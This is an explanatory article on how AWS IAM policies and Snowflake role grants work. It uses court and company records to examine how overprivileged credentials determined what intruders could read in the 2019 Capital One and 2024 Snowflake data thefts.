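# Overprivileged cloud identities and blast radius in the Capital One and Snowflake thefts

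## How cloud permissions work and what the two thefts were

Many companies keep their data on computers that belong to someone else. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power over the internet, and Snowflake sells a platform on which customers store and query tables of data. Strangers are kept out of the files in such systems by permissions, which are rules about who may do what to which data, rather than by a locked server room. In 2019 an intruder with one stolen credential copied data on about 100 million people from the storage that the US bank Capital One rented from AWS. In 2024 thieves with stolen logins copied data from many of Snowflake's customers. How much permissions contributed to the size of each theft depends on which rules had been set beforehand and how a cloud system applies them.

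### How AWS answers a request

An identity is a user, program or machine that a cloud system recognises and grants permissions to. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or temporary token, that proves which identity is making a request. AWS's *How IAM works* describes two steps in how its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), handles a request. AWS first matches the credential to an identity. It then allows or refuses the request based on the policies that apply, which are written rules specifying which actions an identity may take on which resources.

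In AWS, an identity can also be a role, which is a named set of permissions that a user or machine can take on. Roles come with temporary credentials, and AWS's *Identity and Access Management* page recommends roles for several uses, including programs that run on servers rented from Amazon. The program gets a token and periodically replaces it with a new one. The token's short life limits how long a thief can use a copy, but not what the thief can read during that time.

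AWS denies a request by default unless a policy allows every part of it, including the action and the resource. According to AWS (2025), the software first searches all applicable policies for a statement that denies the request, which overrides any statement that allows it. The software then checks any limits the customer has set for its whole organisation before searching for a statement that allows the request. For most resources in the customer's own account, that statement can be in a policy attached to either the identity or the resource, so finding out what an identity can read requires checking both.

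AWS also records the circumstances of each request, including the time and the internet address it came from, but these affect the permission check only if a policy includes a condition about them. For example, a company can require that requests come from its own network. Without such conditions, AWS allows or denies a request based only on the identity, the action and the resource. It treats a request in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar address the same as the program's ordinary traffic, and the ten-thousandth download in an hour the same as the first. Other tools can watch the logs and raise an alarm.

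### One bucket or all of them

AWS's storage service, S3, keeps files in named containers called buckets. A policy statement has four main parts, which Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, list as the identity, the resource, the actions and the effect (allow or deny). When an administrator attaches the policy directly to an identity, the first part goes without saying. Here is a policy for a program that has to read files from a bucket called "invoices":

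```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"],
    "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::invoices",
                 "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"]
  }]
}
```

The bucket appears twice because AWS treats a bucket and the files in it as separate resources. AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3* uses the plain name for the bucket and the name followed by a slash and an asterisk for all the files inside. The asterisk is a wildcard, a pattern that can match many actions or resources. A thief who steals this program's credential can list and download every file in "invoices", but this policy gives no access to the customer's other buckets, even if there are 500 of them.

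The second version differs in one element:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The program works as before, so nobody notices a difference in normal use. The thief can now read the files in all 501 buckets, unless another rule denies access or a file is encrypted with a separate key. The policy also covers any buckets the customer creates later.

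A wildcard can match some names rather than all of them, and it is easy to match more than intended. AWS's *Writing IAM Policies* warns against putting an asterisk straight after the name of a bucket called "test", because the pattern would also match "test-bucket" and "testing". Actions can also contain wildcards, as in a sample policy in AWS's *Amazon S3* documentation that allows every action whose name ends in "Object", including deleting files as well as reading them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 S3 actions that match "s3:\*", of which most applications need only a few. A wildcard in the resource usually affects the size of a data theft more than one in the action does. A program with all 106 actions on a single bucket can wreck that bucket, but the extra actions do not let it read other buckets.

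### Seeing names and reading contents

Both versions of the policy contain two actions because listing and reading are different permissions. AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* distinguishes three levels:

| Permission | What it lets an identity do |
| --- | --- |
| s3:ListAllMyBuckets | See the names of all the buckets in the account |
| s3:ListBucket | See the names of the files in a bucket |
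| s3:GetObject | Read the contents of a file |

The middle name is a trap for the unwary, since "ListBucket" lists files and not buckets.

An identity can hold any of the three permissions without the others. People who use AWS's web console need permission to list every bucket in the account because the console displays them all, so the sample console policy in *Writing IAM Policies* lets a user see all the bucket names but open only one bucket. A thief with that user's credential could list all 500 buckets in an account but read only one. Under the wildcard policy above, a thief can read any file in the account but cannot list the buckets, and would have to guess their names or find them elsewhere. The number of buckets an intruder listed is therefore weak evidence of how many the intruder could read.

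Adding a single line to a policy can let someone who could see only the names of files read their contents. Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that in December 2021 AWS mistakenly added s3:GetObject, the permission to read files, to a ready-made policy for its own support staff. AWS had meant the policy to show them only information about customers' files.

An identity that can read a file in a bucket can also copy it out. Copying requires the same s3:GetObject permission on the source as reading, plus permission to write to the destination, which a thief can arrange in storage of their own. If the customer has encrypted the file with a key that it manages in AWS's key service, the reader also needs permission to decrypt with that key. This requirement blocks a thief whose stolen identity lacks the decrypt permission. But if a program reads encrypted files as part of its job, its role has both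 the read and decrypt permissions, and anyone who steals the role's credential gets them too.

### Snowflake's counterpart

Snowflake also allows or refuses each request, but it uses a different method. Each customer has its own Snowflake instance, which Snowflake's documents call an account, with its own users, roles and databases. A large customer may have several accounts. Databases contain schemas, which group the tables that hold the data. Like AWS, Snowflake refuses access by default. According to Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control*, no "super-user" can bypass the checks.

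Administrators mostly give permissions to roles, then grant the roles to users. They can also grant one role to another, and the receiving role inherits the granted role's permissions. Suppose a "payroll reader" role can read the salary table, and an administrator grants it to a "finance" role, then grants "finance" to an "executive" role. A user with the executive role can read the salary table, although no one gave that role access to the table directly. Finding out what a user can read therefore requires following the chain of grants to its end. A user may also hold several roles, and can switch between them or turn them on together during a session. A thief who logs in as that user can do the same, so the role active at login may not show everything the thief can open.

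Snowflake's *Configuring access control* lists the four grants a role needs to query a single table: use of the database, use of the schema, permission to select from the table, and use of a warehouse. In Snowflake, a warehouse is the cluster of computers that runs the query, and it stores no data.

Snowflake also separates permission to see names from permission to read contents. *Mapping Snowflake's Access Landscape* (2024), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, notes that listing the tables in a schema requires at least permission to use the schema, while reading their rows requires the select permission. Snowflake's closest equivalent to a wildcard is a grant on "all tables" in a schema. Unlike the asterisk in an AWS policy, it covers only the tables that exist when it is issued. A separate grant on "future tables" covers those created later, so if an administrator issues both,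 the role's access grows with the database.

The built-in role ACCOUNTADMIN is at the top of the hierarchy. Snowflake recommends that customers connect all the roles they create, directly or through other roles, to an administrator role just below it. This keeps tables manageable when the role that owns them falls out of use, but it also lets one login with ACCOUNTADMIN read almost everything in the instance. Another built-in role, SECURITYADMIN, can change any grant in the instance, including its own. It could give itself full access to a table within a minute of having none, so a list of its current permissions may understate what someone who stole a login with that role could get.

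### Least privilege, reach and blast radius

The rule against such broad permissions is older than cloud computing. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this the principle of least privilege and compared it with the military's "need to know" rule. Its main benefit, they wrote, is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. The same reasoning applies to a stolen credential, because the system cannot tell the thief from the owner. An excess permission is one that an identity holds but does not need for its work.

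Saltzer and Schroeder also used the word "domain" for the objects an identity can access directly at a given moment. A more useful measure for theft is an identity's reach, which is all the data its permissions let it read, directly or by taking on other roles. In the Snowflake example above, the salary table is within the executive's reach. The blast radius of a credential is the most harm its theft could cause. Harm includes deleting and corrupting data, so the blast radius can be large even when the reach is small. Reach is the upper limit on how much data a thief can steal, but a thief may take much less because they run out of time, want only certain files or never find the rest.

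One of Yeboah-Duako and Datta's examples shows why it helps to keep these terms separate. They examined a task management application made up of five small programs that shared one database table. Each program needed one permission and held six, so removing the excess would cut the permissions by 83.3 percent. The program that displays the task list needed only the permission to scan the table. Its excess permissions would let a thief with its credential alter or delete tasks. Removing them would shrink the blast radius considerably, but the thief could still read the entire table, because displaying the list requires it. In contrast, a thief with the credential of a program that only adds new tasks could read nothing once its excess permissions were removed.

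Least privilege limits an identity's reach to what its job requires, which can still be a lot. A backup program that has to read every file in a company can fully satisfy the principle, and its credential can still be the best one to steal. Reducing its reach would mean changing the job, for instance by splitting the backup among several programs, each with its own role.

AI developers use the same kind of storage for model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model with suitable computers and software, without further access to the developer's systems.

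### The two thefts

An intruder stole data from Capital One in March 2019, and the bank announced the theft that July. The intruder used a temporary credential for an AWS role that the bank had assigned to a firewall, a server that filters traffic to its web applications. The intruder obtained the credential through server-side request forgery (SSRF), which tricks a server into making a request on an outsider's behalf. In this case, the server requested its own credential. The intruder then used the credential to list more than 700 storage buckets and copy data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

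The Snowflake thefts happened in the spring of 2024, and Snowflake publicly addressed them on June 2. The thieves used the logins of individual users at Snowflake's customers. Within two weeks, SpecterOps noted that the campaign had targeted these credentials, not Snowflake's own production systems. Each login belongs to a user in one instance, so the thieves needed at least one for every instance they entered. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, said that it and Snowflake had warned about 165 organisations of possible exposure, which does not mean that all of them had data stolen. From one customer, a telephone company, the thieves took about 50 billion records of calls and texts.

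## Court records on the Capital One firewall role

On 29 July 2019, the day Capital One announced the theft, FBI agent Joel Martini swore to a twelve-page criminal complaint in Seattle. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, Martini (2019) accused Paige Thompson, an engineer who had left AWS in 2016, and described how she used the stolen firewall role. A complaint only has to show probable cause, meaning enough evidence to justify an arrest. Much of the technical detail came from Capital One, which had searched its own logs. The bank knew its systems best, but it had little reason to volunteer that its permissions were too broad.

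A grand jury charged Thompson in August 2019 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Indictment*, 2019) and added charges in June 2021 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Superseding Indictment*, 2021).

### The three commands

The investigation began with an email on 17 July 2019, in which a stranger told Capital One that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A file there, dated 21 April, contained the internet address of one of the bank's servers, the code for three commands and a list of more than 700 buckets. Capital One ran the commands and told Martini that they worked. The names on the list matched the bank's own buckets.

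The first command obtained a temporary credential for a role. Martini redacted most of the role's name, leaving "WAF-Role" (WAF usually stands for web application firewall). The second command used that credential to list the bank's buckets, and the third, a "sync" command, copied data from them.

Martini wrote that a firewall misconfiguration let outside commands reach the server, but did not explain how the intruder got the server's credential. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the firewall relayed the intruder's request to an internal AWS "metadata" service, from which a rented server can request its current credential. This is the server-side request forgery described earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a simulation that assumed the intruder could run commands on the server itself, though its author acknowledged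 not knowing how.

Evidence from the trial fits the relay better. *Clouded Judgment*, a magazine account of the case (Cassidy, 2023), describes a handwritten note that reached an AWS security engineer at a Seattle hotel in May 2019. The note described an open proxy (a server that relays requests for anyone), mentioned security credentials, and gave an address that belonged to Capital One. AWS told the bank, which found nothing it thought worth pursuing. Both routes end with the same credential, so the intruder could read the same amount of data either way.

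AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. Since the commands worked, the role must have had at least these permissions:

| Command | Permission needed | Where the role must have held it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain the credential | None in S3 | Not applicable |
| List the buckets | s3:ListAllMyBuckets | The whole account |
| Copy the data | s3:ListBucket and s3:GetObject | Each bucket the intruder copied from |

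The copy command needs two permissions because it lists the files in a bucket before reading them. If the bank encrypted the files with its own keys, the role must also have had permission to use those keys.

The bank's logs show the intruder listing buckets several times on 22 March and again on 21 April. A role's temporary credential expires within hours, so one stolen credential could not have worked on both dates. But anyone could repeat the first command to get a new one while the firewall flaw stayed open, so the short expiry did little to protect Capital One.

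### How the firewall normally used its role

Two details in the complaint are relevant to whether the role had excess permissions. Capital One told Martini that the role does not normally list the bank's buckets. The bank's logs also showed that between 1 January and 20 July 2019 the role opened one of the stolen files only once, on 22 March, when the intruder copied it.

In the complaint, both details help identify the intruder. If the firewall does not normally list buckets, a list command run under its role probably came from someone else. On 4 July, an account under Thompson's name had also posted a message asking about the same file. Martini may have given only these two details about the role's normal work because he was building a case against a suspect and did not need to judge the bank's permissions.

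The role's permission to list buckets looks excessive, since the firewall did not ordinarily use it. Capital One could probably have removed it without disrupting anything, unless the firewall needed it for some rare task. Without the list of bucket names, the intruder might have stolen much less, but the role would still have had access to the same data.

The stolen file is better evidence about what the role could access. Its name ended in "snappy.parquet", which usually means a compressed table for data analysis, and a program that filters web traffic has no obvious reason to open one. In the 201 days that the bank's statement covers, the role opened the file only on the day of the theft.

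But this is only one file, and a program can have a good reason to read a bucket without touching most of its files, for instance if it only picks up the newest file each morning. To show that the role did not need the bucket at all, Capital One would have had to run the same search for every file in it and look back further than January, since some jobs run once a year. Any tool that trims permissions based on logs has the same problem. The two details make it likely that the role had more permissions than the firewall needed, but they do not show how many more.

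### Seven hundred names and an unpublished policy

According to the complaint, the intruder listed more than 700 buckets and copied data from some of them, two facts that people often confuse. Martini wrote that the credential gave access to "certain of" the bank's folders, and that Capital One's own test of the commands extracted data from "certain of" the listed buckets. He did not say how many buckets were copied.

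The complaint also does not include the role's policy, so any claim about the policy's wording is an inference. KrebsOnSecurity made such a claim in August 2019, writing that the firewall "for whatever reason" had permission to list the files in any bucket and read each of them. That may be right, but it goes further than the complaint, whose phrase "certain of" suggests more limited access.

Those two words don't establish how many of the 700 buckets the role could read. They would be true if it could read only 20, and also if it could read all of them but the intruder copied only some. Martini does describe the copy command as limited to buckets for which the role had "the requisite permissions". But the U.S. Attorney's Office used nearly the same phrase in August 2019 about all of Thompson's alleged victims, so it may be prosecutors' cautious standard wording rather than a finding about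 Capital One.

Several quite different policies would fit the record:

- a wildcard covering every bucket in the account, with the intruder copying only what looked interesting;
- a wildcard covering every bucket, with separate encryption keys blocking some of them;
- a wildcard covering only buckets whose names began a certain way;
- a list of named buckets that happened to include the credit card applications;
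- a narrow policy on the role, with policies on the buckets themselves letting it in.

The first would be gross carelessness, while the fourth could result from a single bad entry in an otherwise careful list. The court papers don't include enough detail to distinguish them, although an administrator would have had to do very different things to prevent the theft in each case.

There may have been a second role. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reviewed months of Thompson's Slack posts and found a list of stolen databases in which two items, both with names beginning "ISRM-WAF", belonged to Capital One. Martini mentions a post in which Thompson linked a "WAF-Webrole" to the bank. "WAF-Webrole" could be another role or just a different label for the same one. All the copying from Capital One that Martini describes in detail took place under the name ending in "WAF-Role".

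### Why the firewall could read storage at all

A firewall might use a storage bucket to save its logs or load its filtering rules. Neither job involves reading credit card applications, and the complaint and the indictments do not explain how the role got permission to read them.

Prosecutors did not need to explain the role's permissions, because their wire fraud theory applied whether Capital One had set them well or badly. Under that theory, Thompson's use of the role was fraudulent because her copy commands implied that they came from someone entitled to send them. AWS checked the credential, found that the role had permission, and executed the commands.

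If anything, loose security helped the defence, which argued that the servers had "automatically granted" Thompson authorisation by handing over the credentials. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), Judge Robert Lasnik rejected this as a reason to dismiss the charges. He wrote that only a computer's owner or a similar authority can authorise someone to use it, and that being technically able to get in is not the same as being authorised. The order describes the stolen roles as having permission to view and copy data, but this is not independent evidence of what the roles could do, because a judge has to take the indictment's allegations as true at that stage.

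Shortly before the trial, Judge Lasnik ruled on what the jury could hear about the victims' security (the law firm Severson published the text). A victim's negligence is no defence to wire fraud, so the defence could not use Capital One's other security weaknesses to argue negligence on that charge. It could use them against the computer fraud charges, where they might show that access was open to the public. It could also question the bank's witnesses about an $80 million fine from the bank's regulator. The jury could therefore hear a good deal about lax security, but did not have to decide whether the firewall role was too broad.

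According to Cassidy, Michael Fisk, Capital One's deputy chief information security officer, admitted that the firewall installation was a "misconfiguration". Steve Schuster, who led incident response at AWS, testified that the responsibility was Capital One's. Fisk's admission concerns how the intruder obtained the credential, and Cassidy reports no testimony on why the credential opened the files. The verdict in June 2022 found Thompson guilty of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud, but did not decide whether the firewall should have been able to read the data.

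Customers who sued Capital One and Amazon had a better reason to press the point, because their case depended on the companies having been careless. In September 2020 a federal court in Virginia let most of their claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were true, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). The consumer cases ended in a $190 million settlement, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Lasnik kept the settlement out of the criminal trial because settlements are not a reliable sign of misconduct. They are also not a reliable guide to what a policy contained.

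Academics have mostly studied the case at the level of the institution. In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues ask why the security rules that companies must comply with did not prevent the theft. A company could answer that question without publishing any individual role's policy.

### What was in the files

Martini's complaint gives lower figures than Capital One announced the same day. Relying on information from the bank, Martini wrote that the theft probably involved "tens of millions" of credit card applications, with about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The *Class Action Complaint* (2021), filed by Brandi Edmondson and four other customers, reports that the bank announced over 100 million people affected in the United States and six million in Canada. It also gives about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000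 bank account numbers. The August 2019 indictment refers to about 100 million applicants. The Ninth Circuit referred to 98 million Americans when it reviewed Thompson's sentence in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025).

According to Edmondson and the other plaintiffs, most of the people affected had applied for credit cards between 2005 and 2019. The role could therefore read up to 14 years of stored applications. A bank that deletes old applications, or moves them to a bucket its everyday roles cannot read, loses less data if the same credential is stolen, even if the role's policy is unchanged.

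There were far fewer Social Security numbers than people affected, although Capital One asks applicants for theirs, which might suggest a figure close to 100 million. Martini explains that the bank had "tokenized or encrypted" some of the information, including Social Security numbers. Tokenising a field means replacing the real value with a meaningless stand-in and keeping the list that matches stand-ins to real values in a separate system. A thief who copies the file gets the stand-ins. Turning them back into Social Security numbers requires access to the other system, which the role that reads the file need not have.

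The protection had a large effect. If nearly all of the 100 million US applicants gave a Social Security number, and 140,000 numbers came out readable, the theft exposed about one in 700, or about one in 800 with Martini's lower figure. This estimate is rough because the sources do not give the total number of Social Security numbers that the stolen files would have held without the protection. The effect would still be large unless that total were very far from 100 million.

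*New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* reports that customers alleged in a lawsuit that the bank's encryption did not help, because a role's credential automatically decrypts whatever the role may read. The allegation is consistent with how AWS handles whole files encrypted in storage, which it decrypts for a role that has permission both to read them and to use their key. If fields are instead tokenised or encrypted separately, the bank can let a role read an application without letting it read the Social Security number in it.

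Capital One left other fields readable, including names, addresses, dates of birth and credit history, which made the theft serious even for people whose Social Security numbers stayed hidden. Some Social Security numbers were also exposed. The bank sent one plaintiff, Brandon Hausauer, a letter saying that the intruder had obtained his business tax number, which was also his Social Security number. His case suggests that a protected number could be exposed if it appeared in a field the bank treated as less sensitive. The letter does not explain how the other 140,000 numbers were exposed.

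Thompson noticed the readable Social Security numbers, and in June 2019 she wrote to a security consultant that the data included them "with full name and dob". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges for Wire Fraud* (2019) reports that investigators found no evidence that she sold or shared any of the data. Her actions after the theft, rather than the bank's permissions, kept the harm below what the role's reach would have allowed.

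### The other victims of the same method

Thompson had written a program that scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to AWS customers for firewalls with the same kind of flaw as Capital One's. According to the Ninth Circuit, she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them.

The case is the closest the court record comes to an experiment on permissions. One person used one method on some 200 organisations, mostly within a few months, and obtained a working credential from each. She took data on about 100 million people from one organisation, but the court record shows no data stolen from around 170 others, so the difference arose after she had stolen the credentials.

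The most obvious possible explanation for why many AWS customers with the same firewall flaw lost no data is that their firewalls' roles had narrower permissions. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Thompson ran the copy command "if the credentials permitted", which suggests that many of the roles could not read any storage. But the court was reviewing a prison sentence and did not say why the other organisations lost nothing. Some may have had empty buckets. Thompson may not have tried to copy data from others, or may have lost interest after seeing their bucket names.

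The U.S. Attorney's Office describes seven of the other victims in the 2021 indictment without naming them: a state agency, a foreign telecommunications conglomerate, a public research university and four technology companies, one of which sold data and threat protection. For five of the seven, it gives a date on which Thompson obtained information, and all five dates fall between 5 March and 5 April 2019. It does not say how many buckets each role could list or read, or how much data each victim lost.

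The charges give only a faint clue to how much each role could reach. Prosecutors alleged that the information from three of the five victims was worth more than $5,000, a legal threshold for a more serious offence. They made no such allegation about the other two, the threat protection company and a supplier of education technology. The threshold depends on the value of the information rather than the reach of the role, so a role with very wide reach could fall below it if the files had little value, and access to a single bucket could easily be enough to pass it.

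Other accounts give only totals for the stolen data. According to Fortune (2019), prosecutors said they had seized "multiple terabytes" of data stolen from companies, educational institutions and other organisations, and that not all of these intrusions involved personal information. KrebsOnSecurity estimated that the list Thompson posted on Slack pointed to tens of gigabytes from other large companies. The U.S. Attorney's Office release *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency* names Michigan State University as a victim but does not describe what the university's role could access.

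Thompson also used some of the stolen credentials to start new servers at the victims' expense and mine cryptocurrency on them. The 2021 indictment names two of the affected technology companies. Starting a server requires different permissions from reading files, so a role that could start servers but read no buckets would have given her no access to stored files, but its blast radius would still have included a large AWS bill.

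Even all 200 policies would not allow a fair comparison, because Capital One stored far more personal data than most of the organisations on Thompson's list. A software startup could have let its firewall read every file it owned and lost records on only a few thousand people. A bank with 14 years of applications in a handful of buckets could lose records on 100 million people through a role that read only those buckets. Separating the effect of permissions from the effect of size would require knowing how much data each victim stored and what share the stolen role could read. The court records do not give that share for any victim, including Capital One.

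## Court and company records on the Snowflake logins

On 10 October 2024 a grand jury in Seattle indicted Connor Moucka, a Canadian, and John Binns, an American living in Turkey, over the Snowflake thefts. The case is in the same federal court that tried Thompson, and the U.S. Attorney's Office used the same theory of fraud. Prosecutors again did not need to describe the permissions behind the stolen credentials, and they left them out. For five of Snowflake's customers, they stated when the intruders got in and what kind of data the intruders took, which is more detail than they gave for any of Thompson's victims except Capital One.

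Moucka pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to four of the indictment's 20 counts: computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The court scheduled his sentencing for 27 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* does not link the four counts to particular victims, so Moucka may not have admitted every allegation below. Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier who worked with him, also pleaded guilty. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

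Binns was still facing charges on 25 September 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). In August, sources had told Krebs on Security (2026) that he had become a Turkish citizen, which rules out extradition under Turkish law. The indictment's claims about him remain allegations, and a US court may never test them.

In 2024 prosecutors alleged that the men had entered the instances of at least 10 organisations. In 2026 the Justice Department put the number of victims at 165 or more. CRN's *Pure Storage Confirms Snowflake Incident, Sees No Customer Impact* reported a similar number of organisations on Mandiant's June 2024 warning list. Either almost every organisation on that list turned out to be a victim, or prosecutors adopted the earlier count. The Justice Department did not say which in its announcement.

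### What the thieves took from each customer

Prosecutors numbered the victims instead of naming them. Victim-1 is a software provider whose description fits Snowflake, and the other five are its customers.

| Customer | Alleged dates of access in 2024 | Data taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecommunications company (Victim-2) | 14 to 28 April | About 50 billion call and text records |
| Retailer (Victim-3) | 14 April to 24 May | Names, email and home addresses, dates of birth and gift card numbers of millions of customers |
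| Entertainment company (Victim-4) | 14 April to 18 May | Customers' account numbers and home addresses |
| Healthcare company (Victim-5) | 24 May to 1 June | Customers' names and identification numbers |
| European company (Victim-6) | 17 April to 8 May | Names, addresses, Social Security numbers and payroll records of employees in several countries |

The indictment also gives totals of hundreds of millions of customers for the entertainment company and over a million for the healthcare company. Both figures appear only in its descriptions of the conspirators' advertisements for the data, and the sellers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

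The telecommunications company is AT&T. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), AT&T said a theft from its "workspace" on a cloud platform began on the same day, 14 April. JD Supra identifies the platform as Snowflake. The files covered calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers between 1 May and 31 October 2022, and by customers of smaller phone companies that use its network. They showed which numbers each phone had been in contact with, how often, and the total length of the calls over a day or a month. Some records also identified cell sites, which can reveal roughly where a phone was.

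The figure of 50 billion records is consistent with this description. Krebs on Security (2024) put the number of people affected at about 110 million. That is about 450 records per person, or two to three a day over the 184 days, which is plausible if a typical record summarizes one phone's contact with one other number on one day. The thieves could therefore probably read all of AT&T's records of this kind for those six months, not just a sample or a single region.

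The stolen files covered only half a year of records, plus one day in January 2023 for what AT&T (2024) called "a very small number of customers". They did not include names, the content of calls and texts, or the times at which people made them. AT&T did not explain in its statements why the thieves took no more. The stolen login's role may have lacked permission to read anything else, or the thieves may have taken all they wanted. Or AT&T may have loaded only that extract into the workspace, in which case even an administrator's login would have yielded the same 50 billion records.

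Omitting names from the AT&T records protected customers less than tokenising Social Security numbers did at Capital One. AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a phone number with free online tools. The records' age also mattered, as it did with Capital One's old credit card applications. Nearly all the AT&T records were between about 18 months and two years old when the thieves copied them, so deleting records after a year would have prevented almost the entire loss, whatever permissions the login had.

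A stolen login keeps its access until someone disables it or changes its grants. AT&T learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, but by its own account the copying continued until 25 April. Prosecutors list 24 April as one of the days on which Moucka and Binns took records, so the intruders could still read the data five days after the first warning.

Changing the permissions could not help once the thieves had copies. The records covered nearly every AT&T customer, so they would usually include anyone a blackmailer later decided to threaten. Prosecutors say that AT&T paid a ransom on 17 May in exchange for deletion, and that the conspirators sought more money between August and October. Krebs on Security reports that after Moucka's arrest, Wagenius posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

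### What the other losses suggest about access

The European company's loss is clearer evidence of wide access within one instance. The thieves could read payroll records for employees in several countries, along with Social Security numbers. A payroll clerk in one country does not need to see salaries in the others. Someone at head office who reports on the whole group's wage bill might need all the salaries, but probably not the Social Security numbers.

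Snowflake lets a customer limit what each role can see within a table. A row access policy can show each role only the rows for its own country, and a masking policy can hide a sensitive column from roles that have no use for it. If the European company had used both, a clerk's stolen login would have exposed one country's salaries and no Social Security numbers. The indictment does not mention whether the company used either.

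It is also hard to tell how much data any single login gave access to. Prosecutors refer to stolen "access credentials" in the plural and do not say how many the intruders used in each instance. If they used three logins at the retailer, each might have given access to a third of what they took. The indictment singles out one login only at the healthcare company, in an identity theft charge against Moucka involving one real person's username and password on or about 1 June. He may have used other logins there during the previous week.

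The Record's *Canadian man pleads guilty to Snowflake hacks that led to 165 breaches* lists Ticketmaster, Santander, Neiman Marcus, Advance Auto Parts and a large US school district as victims. The indictment does not show whether either of the two retailers, Neiman Marcus and Advance Auto Parts, is Victim-3.

### Which of a user's roles apply at once

A Snowflake administrator can give each user a default role, which becomes the user's primary role at login. The session then has that role's permissions, including inherited ones. Any other roles the user holds are available as secondary roles. The programming interface Snowflake documented at the time let the user set these to "all" or "none" for the session.

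Suppose an analyst holds three separate roles. The default role can read 20 marketing tables, and the other two can read 30 customer support tables and 5 finance tables, respectively. If secondary roles are off at login, the analyst can read only the 20 marketing tables at first, but can turn on secondary roles with one command. The analyst's reach is therefore all 55 tables, whether secondary roles start on or off.

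Activating all of a user's roles at once can also let the user query a table that no single role could. A query needs permission to select from the table and permission to use a warehouse. If these belong to different roles, the query runs only when both roles are active. An administrator who checks each role separately could therefore underestimate what the user can read. Creating new objects is an exception, because Snowflake then checks only the primary role and what it inherits.

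When the thefts began in April 2024, secondary roles were off unless someone had turned them on. Snowflake's *Default value of DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES object property on users changed to ('ALL')* describes the later reversal of that default. For any user without an explicit setting, all of the user's roles now apply from the start of a session. Settings that administrators had already chosen stayed in place, and an administrator can still specify an empty list to start a user's sessions with no secondary roles.

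Snowflake's *2024_08 Bundle (Generally Enabled)* (2024) gives the dates of the change. Customers could try it from October 2024, Snowflake turned it on by default in January and February 2025, and the option to postpone it was removed in March 2025. The same package of changes strengthened the default password rules and, for new accounts, made enrolment in multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) the default. These measures made logins harder to steal, but the package also gave many of them more access from the start.

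The new default would probably have made little difference to the 2024 thefts. A careless thief, or a simple program that copied whatever it could see after logging in, would have missed data that needed another role, but a thief who knew Snowflake could have turned on the other roles. Administrators had little means of preventing this. Snowflake's *DESCRIBE SESSION POLICY*, from a mid-2024 set of changes, lists a new column for the secondary roles a session may use, but calls it "a placeholder for future functionality". Even a working ban on secondary roles would not stop a thief from switching from one primary role to the next and copying each one's tables.

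Moucka and Binns apparently knew Snowflake. Prosecutors allege that the two men used software they called "Rapeflake" to search victims' instances for valuable information and to collect user roles, organisation names and internet addresses. The indictment dates these searches to 17 and 19 April at the retailer and 17 April at the entertainment company. It mentions no such search at AT&T, where the copying began on the first day of access.

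Even a login with few permissions can help with this kind of search. A SpecterOps analyst found that an unprivileged user could list the instance's users, roles and databases. By default, only ACCOUNTADMIN, the top role, could open the views that show which user holds which role and what each role may do. A thief with an ordinary stolen login could therefore learn that a role called something like "payroll_admin" existed, but could not get a full list of who held it.

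Thieves who know each stolen login's roles can start with the most powerful login. If only ten of a company's 500 users can read the customer database, the typical login is nearly harmless, but thieves with 50 logins can read the database if just one belongs to those ten users. The average user's permissions are therefore a poor guide to the likely loss.

### Inferring permissions from the thieves' commands

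SpecterOps also tried to work out what permissions the stolen logins had. Its analyst started from the commands that Mandiant had published from its investigation, with the names of the victims' databases removed:

| Step | Permission needed |
| --- | --- |
| List the tables | Use of the schema that contains them |
| Select every row of a table | Select on the table, plus use of its database and schema |
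| Create a temporary stage, a holding area for files | Permission to create stages in a schema |
| Copy the data into the stage | Permission to write to the stage, which its creator has |

The analyst concluded that the compromised user seemed to have "admin or admin-adjacent privileges", mainly because large customers usually have so many databases and schemas that most ordinary users can see only a few tables, and because companies tend to let few people create stages. Mandiant had also described thieves infecting the computers of contractors who managed Snowflake for several companies, and such contractors often have administrator rights.

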